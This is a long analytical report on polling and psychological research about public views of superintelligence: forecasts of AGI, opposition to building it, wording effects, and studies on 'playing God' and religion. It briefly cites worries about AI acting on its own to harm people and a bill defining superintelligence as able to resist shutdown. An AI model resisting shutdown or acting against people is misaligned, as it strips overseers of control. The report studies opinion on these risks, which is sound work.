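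The Swedish question about "all types of jobs" resembles the question that produced the 2116 forecast. Comparing the Swedes' answers with the 2047 forecast would make them look more sceptical than they may be. The comparison with 2116 is fairer but still rough, because the researchers gave probabilities, while the Swedes first had to choose between "will" and "will not".

GovAI concluded that Americans expected advanced AI much sooner than experts did. By its calculation, the public's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2026, and those of experts in an earlier survey reached it in 2061. But the public was asked about machines that beat the median person at almost all tasks, while the experts were asked about machines better than all humans at all tasks, which is much harder to achieve. GovAI argued that this difference could not explain so large a gap, and cited a 2017 pilot study in which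 Americans also gave early dates. However, the pilot described computers as capable as an average person, so it did not test the experts' definition either.

GovAI's data allow a better comparison, because its sample included 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering who answered the same question as everyone else. Their median estimate was 50% by 2028, compared with 54% for the whole sample, and 73% by 2068, compared with 88%. Most were presumably not AI researchers, and 195 is a small group, but technical training seems to have made people somewhat more cautious about the long run and hardly at all about the next decade.

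*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public the same question about when AI systems would have experiences of their own, and the two groups gave fairly similar estimates. A machine could have experiences without being superintelligent, so this result does not settle whether the groups agree about superintelligence. It does suggest that some of the apparent gap between experts and the public comes from asking them different questions.

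### Whether belief has risen

Jones and Skiena found that Americans agreed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021 that it was possible to build AGI. This is one of the few comparisons that span the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable figures on AI over several years are rare.

The researchers recruited the first sample through Google Surveys, but Google closed that service in late 2022, so they recruited the second through Prolific. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) calls both samples random and representative, but Prolific's panel is opt-in, and a sample keener on technology could by itself explain the increase in belief in AGI. But such a sample would probably also have been more supportive of building AGI, and that support did not change significantly.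 The increase may well be real, though its size is uncertain.

Gao's polls suggest another rise, from 25% to 35%, within about half a year. Gao's post does not say how many people took part. If the samples were random, the rise would exceed the margin of error only if each poll had more than about 160 respondents. Commercial online polls usually have many more than that, so chance is not the most likely explanation, but a change in who answered could still explain the rise.

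By the summer of 2026, many Americans thought that AI could already think at least as well as the average person. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* surveyed 1,110 adult citizens that July. A third (33%) said that AI could think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. They were almost evenly divided over whether AI thinks better or worse than the average college professor. These are views about existing AI, and someone can believe that it thinks better than most people without expecting superintelligence. The poll has no earlier version to compare it with.

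The big national polls that autumn were mostly about harm, speed and control. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

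Respondents who fear extinction or loss of control presumably take very powerful AI seriously, but their answers are only weak evidence that they think superintelligence can be built. They might be thinking of a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or of a fairly unintelligent machine in charge of weapons.

All of these polls also came before November 2026, when news broke of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they cannot show whether the proof changed anyone's mind. It might have less effect on the public than on mathematicians. In July, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was better than humans at factual questions, but only 25% said the same of questions requiring creativity. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could easily assume that it found the proof there.

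## How much of the public opposes building superintelligence?

In the few polls that have asked Americans directly about superintelligence, roughly two thirds opposed building it under present conditions. Polls about AI in general are much more common, and in most of them people wanted development to slow down rather than stop. Pollsters rarely separate people who would never accept superintelligence from those who would accept it once it had been shown to be safe, so it is harder to say how many oppose it permanently.

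### The Future of Life Institute survey

The most detailed poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigning gives it a stake in the result. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results and the descriptions that respondents read. The firm contacted people by text message and through an online panel, weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. It says respondents were randomly selected, but the panel may have been opt-in.

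Respondents read about two technologies. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Examples of what superhuman AI could do included making discoveries that human researchers could not, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

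One less balanced sentence said that, according to many AI researchers, the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only "months or even weeks". This could have alarmed people who had never thought about the subject. But most respondents seem not to have believed it, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

On superhuman AI, the answers fell into these groups:

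- 30% said that nobody should ever develop it.
- 34% said that development should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.
- 16% supported developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible".
- 16% fell in between, in a group that the firm calls "ambiguous".

The institute added the first two groups to get its headline figure of 64%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses the figure to argue that the leading AI companies are at odds with the public. The figure is a fair measure of opposition to building superhuman AI now, but a developer could have used the same data to announce that only 30% of Americans want to rule it out.

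Many opponents also saw good reasons to build superintelligence. Respondents rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI, and a majority called each one a good reason to develop it. Support ranged from 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness to 66% for creating abundance and 67% for solving all major scientific challenges. The 67% who valued the scientific benefits and the 64% who opposed building the technology under present conditions add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents, or almost half of the opponents, must have held both views.

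The six risks got similar ratings. Two thirds (66%) called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 61% said the same of a transformation of human society and values. But 23% called extinction a *bad* reason. Some of them may have thought it too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the question and chosen "bad reason" to say that extinction would be bad. The share answering "bad" was between 22% and 24% for all six risks, which suggests that some people were confused. If so, the survey understates how many took the risks seriously.

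Most respondents (67%) expected superhuman AI to be built anyway, while 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it and 11% were unsure. At least 31% therefore would hold back or forbid superhuman AI but expected developers to build it.

### Other American polls

The oldest comparable result is from September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The 2023 AIMS survey also found 63% in favour of a ban. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in a slightly earlier AI Policy Institute poll of 1,001 people, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

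Several pollsters took up the subject in September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports the result in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

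Quinnipiac University ran two polls on AI in 2026 by calling randomly chosen phone numbers. The first surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second, also published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to a Korean news report by 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The September poll offered four options for the pace of AI development, and the Egyptian news site El Balad reports the results for all four in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

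Other pollsters asked only about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports figures from 17–23 February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports figures that AP-NORC released in October.

| Poll | Object of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | Superintelligence | 63% want regulation to prevent it |
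| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Expert-level AI | 17% never; 40% only once confirmed safe |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | AI development | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
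| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | AI development | Most want to slow it; very few want a complete stop |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Powerful AI systems | 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% same pace; 5% faster |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Pew, February 2026 | Speed of AI development | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure |
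| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | AI in daily life | 55% more harm than good; 34% more good than harm |

### The kind of AI in question

People object more strongly to more capable machines. The Future of Life Institute survey shows this best, because the same people answered the same question about two kinds of AI. The share who would never allow development rose from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI. Total opposition rose less, from 57% to 64%, so describing a more powerful machine mainly turned conditional opponents into permanent ones.

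Britain shows a similar pattern. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults how comfortable they were with three levels of AI. It found that 38% were uncomfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, 50% with AI of human-level intelligence and 60% with AI more intelligent than the average person. YouGov treated the last answer as a reaction to superintelligence, but the question covered any AI more intelligent than the average person. By July 2026, a third of Americans thought such AI already existed. Britons might have been even more uncomfortable with AI that far exceeds the best human experts.

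A poll about AI in general is therefore a poor substitute for one about superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, schoolwork or the electricity that data centres use, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still oppose building superintelligence. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH.

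Younger people may be more worried than older people about AI in general but less opposed to superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 expressed more concern about the speed of AI than people over 60, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But in the Future of Life Institute survey, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older, and 39% of supporters were between 18 and 34.

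The year between the polls might also explain the reversal. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable that year, most of all among young adults, so repeating the earlier poll now might find fewer young supporters. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions recently.

Party differences are smaller than on most political issues. Support for the Sanders and Casar bill was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The gap was wider in an AP-NORC poll, where about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

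### The effect of wording

The September 2026 polls are useful for studying the effect of wording because they took place within a few weeks of each other, when people had been reading much the same news. Public First found that 48% favoured a pause, while Quinnipiac found that only 30% would stop development until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. The two proposals are very similar. The main difference between the questions is that Quinnipiac also offered "slow down", which 47% chose. Public First apparently offered only a pause or business as usual, so people who wanted something milder than a pause had to pick one of those or say they did not know.

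The Data for Progress question had no milder option either. People could only support or oppose a bill that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some of the 68% may have liked only one of the two. The bill also defines superintelligent programs as able to surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. If respondents saw that definition, the bill's supporters were rejecting a machine that people could not switch off, which is easier to oppose than a very intelligent one that obeys.

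The 68% is compatible with the CBS News finding that very few Americans want a complete stop. A complete stop has no end date and would cover medical research and other uses that people value. The bill's pause is temporary, and its permanent ban covers only superintelligence. Someone could support the bill and still tell CBS News that development should only slow down.

Similar differences appeared in 2023. The AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour of slowing AI down, while Public First found 33%, according to a comparison by AI Impacts, a research group. Public First offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, and 39% chose it.

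The way a poll describes AI can affect the results as much as the options it lists. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that April, 48% did. Rethink Priorities allowed more gradations of good and harm, which probably explains part of the gap. But Rethink Priorities also suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine a hostile machine. This fits the Corion experiments, in which autonomy increased the sense of threat.

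Wording has had less effect on which side is larger. In 2026 three pollsters worded their questions about AI's effects differently, and each found more negative than positive views. Quinnipiac's September poll found 53% negative and 34% positive, and the ABC poll found 57% negative and 42% positive. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a wider gap, with 42% expecting AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17% expecting a positive effect. Changing a question can move the share who want a pause by 20 points or more, but no major poll in 2026 found a majority for going faster.

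### Changes over time

To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to repeat the same question. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the results:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
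|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Concern has been almost flat since, even though AI has become much more capable.

Quinnipiac's polls show a later rise. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%, a change well within the margin of error. Much of the increase probably came from people who had been undecided. Between the first two polls, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

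Gallup also found a recent increase. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Pew's question may miss this kind of change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer now, even if their mild unease had since become a firm expectation of harm.

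Concern about the pace of development has probably grown too. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 19% were uncertain. When Pew asked a similar question in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll that May. Different pollsters ran these surveys, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

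No poll series on superintelligence repeats the same question. The results of 63% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 68% in 2026 look like a slow rise, but they come from three different questions. The first asked about the aim of regulation, the second about the conditions for development and the third about a particular bill. Opinion could have moved a long way in either direction between polls without these results showing it.

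### Other countries

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks the United States among the most pessimistic countries about AI, so Americans' answers may not apply elsewhere. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Even so, most Americans described AI's effect on society today as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

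YouGov's British figures are closer to the American ones. Among Britons, 43% thought AGI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Most (57%) expected it to be bad for workers, although half thought it would be good for businesses.

*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of polling in the United States and Britain, cautions against generalising from the two countries to the rest of the world. The caution applies even more to superintelligence, because Ipsos asked about AI as people know it, and enthusiasm for useful products does not imply support for building a machine more capable than any human. People in Asia and Latin America might oppose superintelligence as strongly as Americans do.

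### How firm the opposition is

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls about AI may record "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot. One sign of this would be a large drop in opposition when people can say they are not sure. The Pew and AP-NORC polls on the pace of AI development allow a rough check, since Pew offered a "not sure" option and AP-NORC's published results do not include one. Almost identical shares thought AI was moving too fast, at 63% and 64%. Fewer people in Pew's poll thought the pace was about right or too slow, so the option seems to have drawn people mainly from those groups. The polls were about seven months apart, but the comparison gives no reason to think the majority depends on people who had to guess.

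More people are unsure about specific policies. In the Public First poll, 22% did not know whether to pause AI. That share was 16% among people who voted for the right in 2024 and 13% among those who voted for the left, so many of the undecided must have voted for neither.

Some people also support policies that are hard to combine. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted slow development to follow the pause. The answers from respondents who worked in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Among them, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so a few must have supported both. Answers like these suggest that some people were endorsing a general attitude rather than a particular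 policy.

#### Priority

Few Americans treat AI as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

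Saying that voters "don't care" is probably too strong. They could name only two issues, and some may have left out a danger because they think nobody in politics can do anything about it. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried about losing work to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he had no way of controlling what happened.

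Still, people can express concern about AI in a survey without worrying about it much in daily life. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 how much they worried day to day about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of the public worried only a little or not at all. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The warnings of September 2026 may have changed this, and Quinnipiac found that month that 38% were very concerned about future AI threatening human survival. But Quinnipiac, too, reminded people of the danger before measuring how much it bothered them.

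#### Counterarguments

A majority still supports slowing AI down when the poll question includes a brief argument against it. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on some AI research, YouGov asked about the pause in three ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities then asked a version that briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. It thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support, so the difference may have come from the sample or the answer options instead.

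Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a more even-handed poll from January 2024. Respondents read that some people wanted faster development to improve lives and make economies richer, while others wanted slower development for safety. Respondents preferred slower development by 47% to 24%, and 29% took neither side. That lead is much smaller than the 72% to 8% the AI Policy Institute had found a few months earlier.

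Developers and politicians most often argue that China would pull ahead. The AI Policy Institute tested five versions of this argument in September 2023, and most voters rejected each one. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. The institute opposes the argument it was testing, and a developer might have written a more persuasive version. When the institute gave voters another choice in June 2024, according to Time, half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible and outpace China.

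Pollsters without that interest have found similar results. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% said that competing with China was important, but 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation. Americans seem to care about the competition, but they give it less weight than safety when they have to choose.

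However, the people polled were reacting to a sentence or two, and none of the polls measures how opinion would change after months of advertising or after AI produced a cure for a common cancer. CBS News found that people's reasons for not stopping AI altogether included competition with China and the hope of medical advances, so a medical breakthrough might well weaken support for restrictions.

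Evidence that superintelligence is safe would probably have the most effect on people whose opposition is conditional. The 34% in the Future of Life Institute survey who would wait for confirmation of safety have said what would change their minds, although they may disagree about what counts as confirmation and whom to trust for it. The answers of the 30% who said "never" are harder to interpret because the survey did not ask them why. Some may doubt that anyone could show such a machine to be safe, and others may object to it however safe it was.

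## Do people object to a machine because it would be like a God?

Some people probably object to a machine because it would be like a God, but no published survey or interview study seems to have asked about a "digital God", or about a godlike machine described in other words. The evidence is indirect. Psychologists have studied how people react when scientists seem to play God, how religious people feel about AI, and whether opponents of AI would change their minds if it proved beneficial. Only one small study dealt with machines more intelligent than people, and it did not ask about God. Most of the research concerns people who act like gods, which is only one of the three meanings of "digital God".

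### Whether people see AI as godlike

Films and novels have often given AI a godlike role. Groza, Moldovan and colleagues (2026) list *The Matrix*, *Foundation* and *Dune* among their examples. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) used two small French samples to test whether ordinary people make the same connection.

In the first experiment, 76 psychology students answered the same questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions, taken from a questionnaire on attitudes towards God, included whether the students could trust each of these to protect them and whether they could see it as bad. Answers about AI and robots were very similar to each other, and answers about gods were closer to these than to answers about humans or animals.

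Students' attitudes to gods and to machines were alike mostly in negative feelings. The coefficient linking the two was 0.61 for anger and disappointment, but only 0.17 for trust and other positive feelings. Students who felt let down by gods tended to feel the same about machines, but that doesn't mean they thought a machine was like a god.

In the second experiment, 49 people had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. Just before each string, they saw a term for gods, artificial beings or natural beings, or a neutral phrase, for a quarter of a second. After a term for artificial beings, people took 593 milliseconds on average to recognise religious words such as "sanctuary" and 652 milliseconds to recognise neutral words such as "silhouette". The times after a term for gods were almost the same, at 603 and 662 milliseconds. After the other terms, people recognised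 religious words hardly any faster than neutral ones. Thinking about AI therefore seems to bring religious ideas to mind. Spatola and Urbanska acknowledge that people may simply group gods and machines together because neither is human. They also did not ask whether the resemblance bothered anyone.

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) avoided describing AI as godlike because they thought it might influence people's answers about their faith. They had 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or science and rate how closely they associated each one with the laws of nature. The AI advances scored much lower. The researchers took this as a sign that people see AI, like God, as operating outside natural limits. A simpler explanation is that people may associate discoveries with the laws of nature more closely than they do products.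 One of the AI advances was ChatGPT, a product, while one of the scientific advances was a finding about a region of the brain.

Jackson and colleagues also studied 76 business executives who attended a day-long seminar on AI. The executives left more convinced that automation lets humans break the laws of nature and gives them superhuman abilities. They attributed these godlike powers to the people using the technology, and someone can believe in such powers without objecting to them.

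The closest result from a large poll concerns religious advice. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and 73% said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times. But giving such advice is the role of a priest or a friend, not of God. Pew's researchers described the result as part of a wider reluctance to let AI into personal matters.

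### Aversion to playing God

Commentators have applied the phrase "playing God" to AI companies. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) argues that the companies seem to be moving towards godlike AI even if they are not explicitly trying to. The main psychological research on playing God is older and mostly concerns medicine and biology. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, report seven studies of Americans recruited online. They define playing God broadly, as taking on powers that are above humanity's station or that it cannot control.

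To measure how much a person dislikes this in general, they wrote a questionnaire, which Waytz has also published separately as the *Aversion to Playing God Scale*. People say how far they agree with seven statements, paraphrased here:

1. It bothers me when humans try to take God's role.
2. Playing God is morally wrong.
3. Humans should sometimes leave control to a higher power.
4. Humans should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a role.
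5. God should make decisions about life and death, rather than humans.
6. A nonhuman authority should govern some areas, rather than humans.
7. Some matters lie beyond human influence.

Answers range from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). The researchers reverse the fourth answer, so that a 6 counts as a 1, and then average all seven. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, which suggests that the scale measures a single attitude.

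However, aversion to playing God is an attitude toward humans, and measuring it could give odd results for superintelligence. Someone who wanted a wise machine to run the economy could agree with the sixth statement, since a machine is a nonhuman authority. That person would score as more averse to playing God, even though they would welcome what other people mean by a digital God. An atheist might also disagree with the fifth statement only because they believe there is no God to make the decisions.

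#### Moral judgements

In the first study, which did not use the scale, Waytz and Young took 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning and testing a fetus for desirable characteristics, from earlier national surveys. Of the 164 participants, 82 rated how much each procedure involved playing God, and the other 82 rated how morally acceptable it was. Because the groups were separate, a participant who disliked cloning could not produce the expected link by rating it high on playing God and low on acceptability.

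The researchers averaged the ratings for each procedure and found a correlation of −0.50 between "playing God" and acceptability. Procedures that seemed more like playing God tended to seem less acceptable. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.50 gives 0.25, so differences in the "playing God" ratings could account statistically for about a quarter of the differences in acceptability.

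This correlation compares procedures, not people, so it does not mean that half of the participants objected to playing God, or that playing God was a quarter of anyone's reason for objecting. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 19 procedures. The usual 95% range runs from about −0.06 to −0.78, or from a negligible relationship to a very strong one.

In the second study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. This time the correlations compared people, so they show whether those who saw a practice as playing God also tended to condemn it.

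| Practice | Correlation between "playing God" and acceptability | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | −0.45 | 20% |
| Childhood vaccination | −0.43 | 18% |
| Autonomous military drones | −0.25 | 6% |
| Technologies that cause climate change | −0.17 | 3% |

None of the seven studies included superintelligence. The closest case was drones, which participants read could fire missiles autonomously, but the relationship was weaker for drones than for food or vaccines. People have many other reasons to object to a weapon, such as the risk of killing civilians, and the same could be true of superintelligence. If most opponents worry about extinction or losing their jobs, whether they see building superintelligence as playing God may have little effect on how many oppose it.

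The second study also could not show which judgement came first. A person who already disliked genetically modified food might have called it playing God because that sounded like a suitable criticism. Waytz and Young accept that people may use the phrase to justify a judgement after making it.

#### Money

Three further studies tested whether the questionnaire predicted how people would spend money. Among 304 participants, those with higher scores wanted less government funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research (a correlation of −0.30). They also wanted somewhat more for the Department of Defense and the federal prison system. The researchers had not expected this, and it is a little surprising because people with high scores would rather leave decisions about life and death to God.

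In the other two studies, participants divided 30 cents between charities. High scorers gave slightly less to stem cell research. They also gave slightly less to a group developing rice genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, even though the researchers had told them that the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. Both correlations were −0.13, so scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in donations. The stem cell result also depended on 11 people who made unusually large donations.

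#### Religion

Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God is separate from religiosity. They asked participants how religious they were, how strongly they believed in God and where they stood politically. These answers did not explain the results in the studies of moral judgement and science funding. Among equally religious people, those who objected more to playing God tended to be harsher on new science.

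The evidence from the donation studies is weaker. Once the researchers took religion and politics into account, the relationship between aversion to playing God and donations for modified rice was no longer statistically significant. In the stem cell study, politics and aversion to playing God overlapped so much that neither clearly predicted donations on its own. When religious belief was related to aversion to playing God, believers were usually more averse.

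People who do not believe in God may have a similar objection, such as that scientists should not tamper with nature. Waytz and Young think people dislike human interference in matters they believe God, fate or nature controls. This may apply less to a computer than to a cloned baby, because building a computer does not alter a living thing.

In a pilot study, participants also said that airline executives who conspired to fix prices were playing God, though they did not think the executives were tampering with nature. Having too much power over other people was apparently enough to prompt the accusation. This example may be the most relevant to superintelligence, because it resembles Hogarth's complaint that a few companies are making decisions for everyone. A person could accuse developers of playing God without thinking that intelligence is sacred.

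#### Novelty

New procedures seem more like playing God than old ones. In one study, 494 people read about an established procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. They rated the new one as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26), even though it was safer. They still rated both procedures well on the acceptable side of the scale.

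Waytz and Young repeated the experiment with 903 people, half of whom read about old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders instead. These readers found the new sentencing method no more like playing God than the old one, and *more* acceptable. So people objected to novelty only in science, not to change in general, perhaps because they already expect humans to be in charge of the law.

Reminding people of past cases of playing God had the opposite effect. In the final study, some participants wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, while others wrote about making a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 scientific procedures from the first study. The average rating was about 4.05 out of 7 in the first group and 3.82 in the second. Many of the examples of playing God were ordinary, such as deciding which garden insects to kill or running a small business.

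The researchers left out anyone who could not think of an example, which removed many more people from the groups writing about playing God than from the meal group. People who find playing God offensive may be less willing to say they have done it, so leaving them out could have made those groups look more tolerant. Waytz and Young found that the unequal numbers did not explain the result. The effect was small, and participants rated the procedures straight after writing, so nobody knows whether it would last a week.

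Superintelligence would be about as novel as a technology can be, which could make building it seem more like playing God. If novelty is the main cause of the objection, it should weaken as people get used to advanced AI. Pew has found no such decline in general concern about AI since 2023, but general concern also includes worries about work, schools and much else.

Before ChatGPT existed, Waytz and Young predicted that aversion to playing God would increase opposition to AI and robots. They also hoped that understanding negative attitudes would help scientists soften those attitudes.

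### Religion and fear of AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys on religion and attitudes to AI. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans answered questions about their religiosity and their anxiety about AI. In the second, 411 religious Americans said whether they saw AI as a threat. In both, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI.

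The American survey also tested three possible reasons. More religious people might be less progressive on moral questions, believe more firmly that God created humans in God's own image, or be more averse to playing God. Psychologists call such an intermediate step a mediator. For aversion to playing God to be a mediator, more religious people must be more averse to it, and among equally religious people, those who are more averse must see AI as more of a threat. Multiplying the strengths of these two relationships gives the size of the indirect effect. If each extra point of religiosity went with 0.4 points more aversion, and each extra point of aversion went with 0.5 points more fear of AI, the indirect effect would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points of fear for each point of religiosity.

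The researchers concluded cautiously that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may help to shape the relationship between religion and views of AI. Those moral attitudes are very close to an aversion to playing God, so the result gives some support to the idea that people object to AI partly for that reason. But the survey measured attitudes without changing any of them. Someone who already feared AI might for that reason agree more strongly that humans should not play God, which would produce the same result. Everyone in the American sample was religious, so the survey cannot show whether the same reasoning is common among atheists.

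This fits Waytz and Young's claim that aversion to playing God is separate from religion. Religious people can be more averse on average while many nonreligious people are averse too.

Jackson and colleagues also found that religious people were less favorable to automation, in the United States and around the world, even after accounting for their attitudes toward science. They suggest that religious people may feel more threatened by it. In their experiment, religious participants who read about advances in AI said that these weakened their religious conviction more than advances in science did, while nonreligious participants showed little difference. If AI seems to compete with God, believers have a reason to dislike it that is unrelated to accidents or unemployment. But Jackson and colleagues mainly argue that working with robots and AI makes people less religious. To the extent that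 they are right, part of the relationship runs the other way, because people who like AI and use it a lot may have lost some of their faith by using it.

Other researchers have found that religious people are more open to AI. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that both religious belief and religious practice predicted greater willingness to ask AI for moral advice. They had expected faith to make people wary of such advice. Young, who had worked with Waytz on aversion to playing God, co-wrote the paper. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study of students in Poland and Britain, also describes research in which more religious people were more willing to trust AI.

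In the American studies, religious people were more willing to ask AI for moral advice mainly because they tended to seek moral guidance from many sources. A smaller part of the relationship came from religious people seeing AI as having more authority on moral questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general religious objection to putting a machine in God's place. But people can ask a chatbot whether to forgive a relative and still think it wrong to build a machine far more intelligent than any human. The two results could both be right, because *God or the Machine?* measured anxiety and threat, while Zheng et al. measured willingness to ask for advice.

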